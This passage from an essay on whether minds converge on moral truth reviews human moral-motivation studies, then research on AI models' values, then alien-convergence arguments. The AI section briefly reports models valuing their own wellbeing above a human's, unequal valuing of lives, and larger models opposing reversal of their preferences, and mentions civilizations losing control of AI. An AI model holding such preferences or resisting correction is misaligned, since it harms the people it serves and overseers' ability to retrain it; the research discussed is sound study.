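Sackris offers another explanation of why researchers have failed to confirm that psychopaths cannot make moral judgements. He thinks researchers have wrongly assumed that the brain has a special moral faculty, or a special set of moral emotions, that can break down. If people use many different abilities to judge an act wrong, a psychopath might have some of them and lack others, and there may be no simple answer to whether his judgements are genuine. The same could be true of an alien that predicted our moral verdicts perfectly, argued about them with interest and felt nothing for anyone.

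### Ethics professors

Reflective people who choose to study ethics are closer to what the convergence claim is about. If moral reflection reliably improved conduct, we might expect professional ethicists to behave unusually well.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared the behavior of ethicists with that of other professors in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments about eight matters, such as voting, giving blood, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails. They could sometimes check what people actually did, for instance by sending professors emails that appeared to come from students. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the eight matters.

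The ethicists did have stricter opinions on some matters, especially meat. Sixty per cent of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, compared with 38 per cent of all the professors. The difference between ethicists and non-philosophers in what they reported eating was not statistically significant.

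Many ethicists who disapprove of eating meat probably eat it anyway. If only those without this objection had eaten meat, more than nine in ten of them would have had to eat a mammal that evening, which is hard to believe. Those who object but eat meat aren't necessarily outright hypocrites, since a person can object to eating meat regularly and still have it occasionally. One dinner is also a crude measure of diet, and the professors were describing their own behaviour.

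Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than their colleagues on most matters. This time, though, they both disapproved more of eating meat and reported eating less of it.

Schwitzgebel has since proposed that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them, rather than good by absolute standards. An ethicist who decides that eating meat is wrong can keep eating it and feel that she is doing well enough, because her colleagues eat it too. If this is right, moral discoveries may have little effect on behavior while only a few people accept them, and much more once everyone does. The conduct of a few philosophers would then be a poor guide to what a whole civilization would do if it accepted the same conclusion. But such a civilization might also never change, since each member could wait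 for the others to go first.

### Students who study the ethics of meat

Comparing ethicists with other professors can't show how moral reflection affects people, because those who become ethicists may have been different from the start. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer therefore ran a controlled experiment, reported in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. The researchers later collected the opinions of 1,032 students, along with 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of them.

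After the class, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity. Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in each group contained meat. The share fell to 45 per cent among the students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group.

Belief thus changed by 14 percentage points and behaviour by seven. These figures measure different things, so they do not show that only half of the new belief turned into action. If 14 students in every hundred changed their minds, had previously bought meat as often as everyone else, and then stopped completely, the share of purchases containing meat would fall by 14 per cent of 52, or about seven points, which matches the observed fall. The result is therefore compatible with the persuaded students acting fully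 on their new belief, but equally with most students cutting back a little, whatever they had come to believe.

The experiment also does not show that the new belief caused the change in purchases. The class might have made meat seem disgusting, or led students to think that their friends disapproved of it. In a second study, the same researchers gave 730 students an article on vegetarianism and a discussion, and showed half of them a film with footage of factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and students again bought less meat. The film made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that shocking images caused most of the change. Meat purchases stayed constant among 226 students who had not received this teaching, so a general change in students' purchases probably does not explain the fall.

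Changes like these can last. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2023) followed students who had heard a single talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Over three years, they chose meat about 5.6 percentage points less often than a comparison group, with no sign of reverting. Some of them may have changed for the sake of their own health, so this is weaker evidence about moral motives than the philosophy classes provide.

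Taken together, the studies of meat eating are more encouraging than the findings on what ethics professors eat. An hour or two of argument led a noticeable minority of students to change what they ate, even though they enjoyed lunch less. But this was a small sacrifice. Nobody has run an experiment in which accepting the conclusion would mean giving up a career, a fortune or a way of life. The household would have to let its line of descent end.

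### Believing that there are moral truths

Believing that morality is objective could make people behave better. Liane Young and A. J. Durwin tested this in *Moral Realism as Moral Motivation* (2013). A street canvasser collecting for poor children asked some passers-by whether some things are simply right or wrong wherever a person comes from, a question that suggested moral realism. The canvasser asked others a question suggesting that morality depends on culture, and asked a third group neither question. People who heard the realist question were about twice as likely to donate as those in either other group. In a second experiment, online participants who had considered realism said they would give more than those who had considered anti-realism.

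The result is uncertain because psychologists have failed to replicate many experiments in which a brief prompt seemed to change behaviour. The realist question may also have reminded people of their duties without changing their views about metaethics. Even if believing in moral truths does motivate people, it could do so whether or not the belief is correct. Two species that both came to believe in moral realism might just become more devoted to the different values they already had.

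People's confidence in objective morality also seems to weaken when they think about aliens. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues described acts such as a man stabbing a passer-by to test the sharpness of a new knife. In the scenarios, one of the participant's classmates thought the act was wrong, while either another classmate, a member of an isolated warrior society, or an extraterrestrial called a Pentar thought it was permissible. Pentars have no interest in friendship, love or happiness and want only to increase the number of pentagons in the universe.

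Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two must be mistaken. The average rating was about 5.4 for two classmates, 4.4 when one person came from the warrior society and 3.2 when one was a Pentar. So people answered like realists about members of their own culture and more like relativists about minds very different from their own.

What students think does not determine whether moral truths apply to Pentars. But the finding matters for the Moral Twin Earth argument, which relies on the intuition that humans and aliens with different standards really disagree. This intuition may be weaker for minds as strange as the Pentars' than for the people of Moral Twin Earth, who are much more like us. Participants might also have thought that the Pentar and the classmate disagreed in their attitudes, even though neither was mistaken.

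### From humans to other species

Internalism is the claim that any possible mind that makes a moral judgement is at least somewhat motivated by it, so studies of humans could not prove it, however many people turned out to be motivated. A single person who made a genuine moral judgement and was entirely unmoved by it would disprove internalism, but philosophers would still have to agree that the judgement was genuine.

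Human experiments also have trouble separating the effect of a moral belief from the effect of desires that people already had. Most students disliked animal suffering long before they read any philosophy. An externalist can say that the class only told them how to act on this dislike, as Strandberg says of the man who learns that beggars will not spend his money on drugs. To predict what an alien would do, we would need to know how the same argument would affect someone who had never minded suffering. Psychopathic offenders are the nearest human example, and they often break rules that they can correctly identify. But they grew up among people who taught them these rules and punished violations. A species made up entirely of such individuals might never have worked out the rules.

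The studies are more useful as evidence about how strong moral motives are in a social primate that depends on its reputation and copies its neighbours. In humans, these motives are strong enough to change what some people eat, but often too weak to change what ethicists eat. Another species could have evolved to find acting against its own moral judgement as unbearable as we find holding a hand in a flame. If the household were like that, it would save the forty as soon as its philosophers convinced it that it should.

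## Tests of whether AI models arrive at the same values

Everyone in the studies of moral motivation had a human brain, a human upbringing and other people to answer to. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have none of these. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people, which is called pre-training. In post-training, they then reward the kinds of answer they want, such as helpful and harmless ones.

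If intelligence tends to lead reasoners to the same moral truths, AI models might show some sign of it. They work very differently from human brains, and researchers can ask them the same question thousands of times. They also vary in ability, so researchers can check whether more capable models agree more. But this is only a partial test, because all of the models learned from human writing.

### Choices between 500 outcomes

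Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared the preferences of 23 models. They used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, in both orders, and recorded how often it chose each one.

They then looked for utilities, numbers measuring how much a model prefers each outcome, that would explain these choices. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

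Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence by checking how decisively a model chose, how well its utilities predicted its choices, and how often its preferences were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, did better on all three measures. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three options produced circular preferences.

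Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had substantially more similar utilities, across different families of models. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are exactly proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

We would expect more capable models to have more similar utilities if intelligence led to shared values, but there are more mundane explanations. Weaker models answer less consistently, which adds noise to estimates of their utilities and makes two weak models with the same underlying preferences look less alike than they are. Part of the rise in similarity may therefore come from more consistent answers rather than closer values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that strong models agree because developers pre-trained them on much the same text.

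Some of the preferences are also unlikely to be moral truths. OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices implying that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

### Agreement on everyday questions

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten developers choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. They too found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. Pairs of models tended to rank types of question similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean identical rankings). All 20 tended to avoid requests for ethical judgements. Their rankings of tasks from different industries agreed less, with correlations of around 0.5 to 0.6, but real estate generally came near the bottom.

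The low ranking of real estate must come from something in the way developers make models, although Wang and colleagues could not trace it to any training objective. No realist would explain it as the discovery of a truth about real estate. If training can accidentally give models from rival companies the same tastes, it could also give them the same moral opinions.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found even closer agreement about values among models. They turned 3,000 requests for advice posted on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered four actions, each expressing a different value, such as security, tradition or benevolence. They calculated how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each value. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99, whereas correlations between pairs of human participants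 ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

These figures exaggerate the contrast. They compare averages over thousands of choices, so two models could recommend different actions in many individual cases and still favour each value equally often. Each person answered only about 107 questions, so chance would have made the human results more varied. The average human result also correlated at 0.99 with the models' average. Models trained on the writing of millions of people would probably resemble the average person in this way whether or not the average person was right.

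*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. Most models' values were further from those of the most similar country than any two countries' values were from each other. This could be consistent with evidence that models are closer to people, because Huang and colleagues found that models put values in much the same order as people do but score them higher. Zhang and colleagues attribute the models' narrow range of values to post-training, which aims to make models stable and controllable.

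### Whether the answers reveal values

Small changes in wording can create or remove an apparent moral difference between models. An earlier study reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, gave more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than GPT-4o, which might suggest that more reasoning leads to utilitarianism. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), however, reports that GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the question was reworded, just like the reasoning models. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) likewise warns that surveys of models' cultural values may measure the design of the survey.

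Preferences can look coherent under one method and incoherent under another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes tests in which six models gave numerical answers to different kinds of question about the same offers. No single set of preferences could explain all of the answers, and some implied opposite choices.

Simple choices between two outcomes have given more reliable results. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure on seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), and the estimated utilities correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices set aside for checking. But they found no reliable effect when they offered models preferred outcomes as an incentive to do tasks better.

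Models that write similar things can also behave differently. Wang and colleagues let each model write 20 essays on any subject, and 84 per cent of the essays were contemplative, with memory and attention among the favourite themes. When given free time with web search and a computer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Huang and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.32, between the values models claimed in a questionnaire and the values expressed in their advice, compared with 0.41 for people. Most of these studies therefore provide evidence about whether models' stated judgements converge, and much less about whether their motives or actions do.

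### Norms shared by advanced civilizations

Human writing gives models the most guidance on everyday questions. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* describes experiments from early 2026 on much stranger questions. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, and "ECL" is a theory about cooperation between distant agents.) The experiments build on Bostrom's (2024) suggestion, in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, that the preferences of advanced civilizations might create norms that humans and their AI systems should follow.

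In *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, AI models first wrote constitutions, documents that set out the principles a model should follow. Six AI "delegates" proposed amendments to a list of 37 principles based on an early constitution from Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's website, five delegates represented Kantian, consequentialist, contractualist and virtue-ethical views and those of the Kyoto School, a Japanese philosophical tradition, while the sixth represented the cosmic norms. Another model combined the amendments into two constitutions, one expressing 10 per cent confidence that such norms exist and the other 90 per cent.

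The author then gave models 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths, with and without a constitution in the prompt. In each scenario, a model had to choose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering, and following the cosmic norms, whatever they might be.

| Model | Choices without a constitution | Change in cosmic-norm choices with the 90 per cent constitution |
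|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strongly favoured human welfare | Up 4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% human welfare, 40% suffering, 7% cosmic norms | Up 3 points |
| GPT-5.1 | Strongly favoured reducing suffering | Down |
| GPT-5.4 | Strongly favoured reducing suffering | Little change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Chose cosmic norms more than Claude or GPT did (18%) | Up 17 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fewer cosmic-norm choices than Gemini 3 Pro, more for humans and suffering | Up 12 points |

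Each model family had its own tendency, and most models resisted the constitution. The author also tried a version that left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only abstract reasoning about which policies very different agents should adopt. Gemini 3 Pro then chose the cosmic norms even more often, 25 points above its starting level. This could mean it was following the reasoning. The author suggests checking this with a constitution of similar length whose logic has been subtly scrambled.

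The author usually ran the 30 scenarios three times, so 3 points is about three answers out of 90, which could easily be chance. Another limitation is that AI models wrote the scenarios. Nobody knows what the cosmic norms are, so two models that both chose to follow them would have agreed to defer to something unknown, without agreeing on what is good.

The differences between model families probably come largely from post-training. *Constitutional AI Alignment* quotes Anthropic as saying that it uses its own constitution at various stages of training, and *Time to think about ASI constitutions* notes that an earlier version of the constitution mainly considered human welfare. Anthropic may therefore have taught Claude its concern for humans. The tendencies also shift between versions from the same company. Opus 4.6 prioritized human welfare 20 points less often than Opus 4.5, and Gemini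 3.1 Pro moved closer to rival models.

### Models that reflect and argue

A single answer is weak evidence of where reflection would lead, so the same project also let models talk at length. In one conversation, two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 discussed Bostrom's idea for about 40 turns. The author had told one copy to be more sympathetic to the idea, but by turn 24 it had largely given in to the critic, and both ended by insisting on human oversight. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which was more adventurous, mostly defended its proposals on the grounds that they would help our own civilization survive.

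Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro that had read a summary of Bostrom's paper agreed on a strategy for dealing with aliens. Two copies that had read the whole paper ended up disagreeing about whether a civilization should make itself visible or hide. Each result comes from a single conversation, so the difference could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that reflection leads even one model to a fixed conclusion. When Gemini, Claude and GPT talked together for 20 rounds, each kept its own outlook.

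Models sometimes persuade one another. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models that agreed about who was to blame in a dilemma also appealed to more similar values, and some adopted values their opponent had mentioned first. But the format of the debate affected their verdicts. *Justice After Identity* (2026) adds that models may settle on safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must give way. For example, if several models agreed that everyone in the household deserved equal respect, we still would not know which member they would give the medicine to.

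More capable models may also be less open to changes in their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences were reversed, which fits Bostrom's prediction that agents protect their goals. But the models were again ranking descriptions, so the result does not show that they would resist retraining.

### What agreement and disagreement can show

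Suppose developers had trained every model on the household's libraries instead of ours. The training data would have included centuries of argument for putting the lineage first, and the models' answers would probably support the household's decision to let the forty die. More capable models might give more similar answers, because they would reproduce the household's outlook more accurately. This agreement would not be evidence that lineages matter more than individuals.

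Existing AI models might agree on values because of how they were trained. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models can pick up moral concepts from large amounts of text without anyone explicitly teaching them morality. Post-training can then make models more alike, since companies want broadly similar assistants. If both stages can produce agreement without any moral truth, a realist can't use that agreement as evidence for moral truth.

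Disagreement between models is just as hard to interpret. If one company rewards answers that put humans first and another rewards answers that put suffering first, their models will disagree even if both could have discovered the same moral truth. A model might even have worked out the truth and still give the answer its developers rewarded.

Researchers could learn more by testing models before and after post-training. Agreement that was already there before post-training would probably come from the training text, while agreement that appeared only afterwards would probably come from the developers' choices. Wang and colleagues could not make this comparison because they had no access to the models' earlier versions.

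To find evidence of moral discovery, researchers would need to train models without teaching them the principle being tested. They could delete from the training text every statement of, and every argument for, the principle that a stranger's good counts as much as one's own. They could then train several models on different collections of text, avoid rewarding the principle in post-training, and let each model reflect alone. If the models all arrived at the principle, and more capable ones did so more often, they could not simply be repeating it.

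They might still be generalising from human ideas, because text about taking turns or imagining oneself in another person's place would remain. Researchers could reduce this problem by training models on writing that consistently favours the opposite principle, as the household's libraries would. If those models still concluded that the forty should live, the case for convergence in belief would be much stronger, although a constructivist could explain the result as well as a realist could. If they only became better at defending the lineage as they grew more capable, we would have good reason to doubt that intelligence leads minds to moral truth.

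## Causes of convergence other than moral truth

AI models that learned from the same writing can agree about values without having discovered any moral truth. Species on different planets have no writing in common, but they might have evolved under similar pressures, passed through similar dangers on their way to space, or made agreements with one another. Any of these could make their values converge with ours even if moral realism is false, so meeting aliens who agreed with us would not by itself show that realism is true.

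### Reflection without moral truth

According to the convergent morality thesis, a non-tiny share of possible minds, including humans, would want roughly the same things after enough reflection. An anti-realist can accept this prediction because it could be true whether or not those things are objectively good.

The main evidence for the thesis is how reflection seems to work among humans. People who think hard about a moral question often reach an answer they could have justified to their former selves. We tend to move towards the views of intelligent people who have thought about a question longer than we have. If we had to choose someone to decide the future of the universe, many of us would care less about their current opinions than about whether they would try seriously to work out what is right. We don't treat taste in music this way, so people seem to expect moral reflection to lead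 towards particular answers.

People whose moral views converge with ours usually share many of our assumptions and ways of arguing, which could explain the convergence. Conformity could also explain it. A student may move towards her teacher's opinion because she admires him. If conformity is the usual explanation, we should not expect to agree with a society we have never met.

Reflection might also lead to agreement on only part of morality. Suppose the members of one society want paperclips for their own sake and those of another want staples. Both would probably work out rules against theft and efficient ways to share resources, because these would help them make more of what they want. But one society would still fill its galaxy with paperclips and the other would fill its galaxy with staples. Human values may likewise combine principles that any society could derive with goals peculiar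 to our species.

A supporter can reply that humans seem able to outgrow such goals. Much of human morality probably developed because it helped people have more descendants, yet few people who reflect on ethics now think that is the point of morality. The household could similarly stop putting its lineage first. But even if both species abandoned their original goals, they might not adopt the same new ones.

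Humans could all agree with one another and still disagree with aliens. Human minds would have to be unusually similar, compared with the range of possible minds, but this doesn't seem so unlikely given how much ancestry and history humans share.

Evolution sometimes produces the same result twice. Squid and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes because light behaves the same way for both. For values to converge similarly, some common feature of the world would have to favor the same values in different species.

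### Races and filters on the way to space

A second argument concerns only species that spread through space, and only the agents who decide what those species' civilizations do. On Earth, these might be the few people with the most influence over the first superintelligent AI systems. Such agents would have won a series of winner-take-most contests.

The first contest is between kinds of life. Whichever kind produces spacefaring civilizations fastest will claim most of the resources, and carbon-based life in water is a good candidate because its ingredients are common and its chemistry is versatile. The planet also matters, because a very small one tends to lose its atmosphere and a very large one may have an atmosphere too thick for light to reach the surface. On a suitable planet, the first species to build advanced technology will probably be social, large-brained and good at learning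 from others. Within that species, regions with plentiful food and energy will overtake the rest, and so will countries that reward science and trade. Companies and individuals will then compete to control the most powerful technology. After these stages, the winners on different planets might be much more alike than intelligent beings in general.

Evolution and the need to cooperate might also make alien and human values more alike. Any animal benefits from being drawn to food and repelled by injury, so pleasure and suffering could be widespread. Large projects attract free-riders, and anyone who delegates work needs to know whether the person doing it is honest, so many societies could develop norms of fairness and honesty. Societies that could not cooperate would be more likely to destroy themselves with nuclear or biological weapons before they left their planet.

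All this gives us some reason to expect successful species to have similar abilities and rules for working together, but less reason to expect them to have similar final goals. The household's species could trade fairly, avoid nuclear war and win every contest while still letting the forty die. The contests could even make the winners alike in ways we would regret, such as being ambitious and indifferent to those who lost. We also have only Earth's history to study, so we could easily mistake an accident for a general law. For example, private companies lead AI development on Earth, but this may be unusual.

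Supporters sometimes add that if we know of nothing that sets humans apart, we should expect alien civilizations to produce about as much value as ours. Even if so, it doesn't follow that they would share our values, just as two lottery tickets with the same expected value don't need to have the same numbers.

### Norms that any society could work out

*Schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal*, a post on an online forum, describes another way in which very different species could agree. It builds on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. If two friends arrange to meet in Paris the next day and then lose contact, they may both go to the Eiffel Tower because each expects the other to think of it. The post describes a thought experiment in which members of every plausible kind of civilization say whether some behaviour is good or bad, and all of them try to give the most common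 answer.

According to the post, the answer for stealing would be "bad". Complex systems need parts that can rely on their own resources. Even in a single cell, chemical processes must not interfere with one another too much. A society that openly approved of stealing would waste much of its effort guarding things. It is hard to think of an equally simple argument for the opposite answer, so everyone would expect everyone else to choose "bad".

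One commenter notes that people who use AI agents to write code often shut one down and take back its resources, and objects that a civilization of such agents, all serving a central superintelligence, might approve of this or never think of it as a moral matter. This objection seems good because rules against stealing are useful mainly where separate parties have their own plans, and some advanced civilizations may have no separate parties.

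The post also distinguishes recognising a norm from following it. A species that robs its neighbours could recognise that most civilizations would call stealing bad, say so when asked, and keep robbing them. It would agree with us about what most civilizations would say, but it might not share our moral beliefs or motives.

### The cosmic host

Powerful civilizations might also agree on norms by making deals or by anticipating one another's choices. Bostrom's argument for a cosmic host draws partly on this idea and depends on a series of assumptions. Researchers have asked AI models to consider the host's norms.

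He first assumes that the host exists, defining it as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, such as galactic civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or beings running our world as a computer simulation. He thinks there probably is a host, since there are several ways for one to exist. For example, the universe may be infinite and so contain infinitely many advanced civilizations. This is the safest assumption, but only because the definition is so broad that the host's members may have nothing in common except power.

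He next assumes that the host does not directly control every region, but may care what happens in the others and can influence them indirectly. Suppose a distant civilization wants us to treat animals well, and we care about the welfare of some beings in its territory. If it treats those beings better when it predicts that we will be kind to animals, we have a reason to be kind, even though we have never communicated. For this to work, each side must predict the other fairly accurately. A civilization that has never observed us may be unable to do that, and some civilizations may not care what happens elsewhere.

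Bostrom supposes that there may be cosmic norms, though he accepts that members of the host could instead be in conflict or ignore one another. Members might come to want the same things because advanced societies that have AI advisers and can redesign themselves all settle on similar values. Or most civilizations might lose control of their AI systems, and these systems might nearly always end up with the same unintended goal, which would produce widespread convergence without any moral insight. Members with different goals might also support a common norm, as two countries at war might both wish that someone powerful enough would force them to stop.

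Distance makes such agreements difficult. A message could take thousands of years to arrive, and neither side could easily check what the other was doing deep inside its own territory. If one civilization were much stronger than the rest, it could impose its wishes, and the others would behave alike out of fear.

Finally, Bostrom argues that we would have reasons to respect cosmic norms. Some are prudential, because the host might affect things we care about. He also suggests three kinds of moral reason. The norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality is. We might owe the host some deference, as a passenger in a sleeping compartment might leave the window open because everyone else wants it open. Or there might be independent moral truths that the host knows better than we do. Only the last of these requires moral realism as defined here. The first would make moral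 truth depend on the attitudes or agreements of powerful beings.

A civilization can respect a norm without sharing the goals behind it. Suppose the household agrees to save members like the forty, and in return a neighbouring civilization protects its lineage elsewhere. The household would act differently but still care mainly about the lineage, and it might let the sick die again if the neighbour disappeared. But people can come to value something for its own sake because it has reliably led to rewards, a process that *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022) calls "intrinsification". Children who grew up under the agreement might therefore care about the sick even after it ended. A machine that protected its final goals would probably not change in this way, so bargains between such machines would be less likely to bring their motives together.

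### Too many choices for reflection to settle

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if there are no objective moral truths, we should not expect reflection to produce close agreement, even among humans. Their main reason is that ethics contains many "free parameters", questions that an anti-realist could answer in different ways without making a mistake.

Suppose one of our descendants and an alien both become hedonists, who think that only pleasure and the absence of suffering matter. They agree about population ethics, fairness, and how minds work. They still have to decide which experiences are best. With advanced technology, they could create a vast range of experiences that nobody has ever had. One might think calm, unchanging bliss was best, and the other might prefer intense, varied excitement. If realism is false, no objective feature of the two experiences determines which is worth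 more. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare expecting agreement in such cases to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

People who are not hedonists also have to decide what besides pleasure makes a life go well, whether anything matters apart from welfare, and how to weigh one good against another. If they think a second galaxy full of music is worth less than the first, they have to decide how much less.

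Small chances of disagreement add up. If two species have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 20 such questions, and the questions are independent, the chance that they agree on all 20 is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and the answers would probably be connected, since someone who values calm in one context may value it in others.

Reflection also involves choices. When two of a person's convictions conflict, she has to decide which to give up. She might trust her intuitions about particular cases, or prefer a simple theory that contradicts some of them. She might also refuse to follow any argument that took her too far from her present values. An anti-realist could say that there is one correct way to reflect, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for subjectivism, suspicion of objective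 correctness in ethics. If each species chooses its own way of reflecting, two species could start with similar values and end up with very different ones.

This argument counts strongly against the idea that species would agree on exactly what to do with a galaxy, but less strongly against looser kinds of convergence. The two hedonists would both prevent agony, and each might think the other's galaxy fairly good. How much their remaining disagreement matters depends on how much better each thinks its own favourite experience is. They might also find a single use of resources that satisfied both. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, for instance, that people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could together create beings who have both.

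Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument also limits the convergent morality thesis, because similar histories could lead species to share broad aims, such as avoiding suffering, without agreeing on every detail. If aliens agreed with us even on details that neither their history nor ours had favoured, that would be surprising, and moral discovery would be one possible explanation.

### Telling discovery from other causes

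Selection and bargaining should lead species to agree on norms that are useful to the parties who follow them, especially among parties who can return favours or retaliate. If species instead discover moral truths and act on them, they could also agree on principles that require great sacrifices from them and mainly protect beings who can do nothing in return.

Moral realism alone does not predict that aliens would protect the powerless. The moral truth might not require it, and Mulgan's imagined aliens follow a quite different principle, which is to leave the universe alone. A principle is suitable for the test if following it requires sacrifice and neither selection nor bargaining gives a species any obvious reason to adopt it. Protecting the powerless is a good example because many human moral theories recommend it and it seldom benefits the protectors.

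How aliens treat their livestock, their machines and the weaker species they meet would be more informative than their trade agreements. Among humans, people who could demand better treatment often got it, while farm animals mostly did not. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention two other groups that cannot speak up for themselves. People could design digital minds that never complain about serving them, and people who will never exist cannot complain that nobody created them.

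| What we learn about an alien species | Could selection or bargaining explain it? | Evidence of moral discovery |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its promises to trading partners | Easily | Almost none |
| It helps weak species that may become strong | Fairly easily, as an investment | Very little |
| It gives up great wealth to protect beings who can never help or harm it | Less easily | Some |
| Several species that never met all do this, and give similar arguments for it | Only if their histories had something else in common | Much more |

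A calculation shows why the rows differ. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that species tend to discover moral truths and act on them. Nearly every successful species would keep promises to its trading partners whether or not this tendency exists, so seeing one do so should leave our estimate at 50 per cent. Now suppose that 30 per cent of species would make great sacrifices for the powerless if the tendency exists, but only 10 per cent would if it doesn't. Seeing a species make such sacrifices would then be three times as likely if the tendency exists, and our estimate should rise to 75 per cent. We don't know the real percentages, and the result depends entirely on them.

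Alien and human values may be closer together because a society can start protecting the powerless for reasons other than moral truth. Bostrom thinks that powerful people, who have more say in forming a society's norms, would not necessarily leave the weak with no protection. Part of an elite might promise protection to the wider population in return for support against its rivals. A rule such as "Help anyone in need!" might begin as a benefit to everyone in a small group, and become very demanding when later generations take it literally and meet large numbers of needy strangers. People may also support a demanding norm because doing so makes them look noble. An instinct to care for the young can also respond, at least weakly, to many other creatures.

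Even a purely prudent civilization might be kind to the weak if it thought it could be weak itself. It can't rule out that something far more powerful exists, and it might hope that powerful beings generally adopt a policy of kindness. Bostrom gives this as one good reason to rescue a bumblebee that has strayed into the house. The bee can't repay us, but we may be similarly weak compared with some much greater power.

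We would also need to know why a species protects the powerless. Its history might show that its members had always felt tenderly towards anything small, in which case natural selection could explain their kindness. Or it might show that they had felt nothing for members who could no longer breed, gained nothing by helping them, and changed only after their philosophers argued that everyone's good counts equally. The second history would be much better evidence for realism, but it would not distinguish realism from constructivism, since both could explain why reasoning had this effect.

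The test can also miss real discoveries. If externalism is true, aliens might know that the powerless matter and do nothing about it, so we would have to study what their philosophers believe as well as how they behave.

Contact between species would make it harder to tell why their values agree, as it does with human societies. If a species had spent a thousand years studying our broadcasts, its agreement with us might be imitation. Species that had never met might still both be compassionate because they had evolved similar forms of parental care, so five compassionate species would not necessarily be five independent pieces of evidence for moral truth.

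### Evidence from a silent sky

We may never learn this much about any alien society, but Mulgan argues that we could get some evidence for objective values with much less information. He thinks that just discovering life that originated separately from ours would make normative non-naturalism somewhat more probable.

Mulgan's argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations. He sorts the proposed solutions into four groups: life is rare, intelligence is rare, intelligent species can't build lasting civilizations among the stars, or they could but choose not to. We have explored only a tiny part of the galaxy. If life had begun twice in that part, it would probably be common, so we could set aside the first group and the other three would become more probable. The fourth group includes Mulgan's own solution, in which objective values restrain every species.

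The logic is sound, but the support may be slight. Suppose we gave the four groups probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. If we then learned only that life is common, we would divide each of the last three by 0.6, and the chance that aliens choose not to expand would rise from 10 to about 17 per cent. If we also learned that intelligence is common, it would rise to about 33 per cent. The probability that they hold back because of objective values would rise in the same proportion, but it might have been tiny to begin with.

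Finding microbes under the ice of a distant moon would suggest that life is common, but intelligence might still be rare. The ruins of a dead civilization would show that intelligence had evolved twice, but would also be a striking example of a civilization that did not last. They could easily favour the view that species can't spread through the galaxy over the view that they won't. A radio signal from a living civilization would be better for Mulgan's argument, especially if its senders clearly had the means to expand and had chosen not to.

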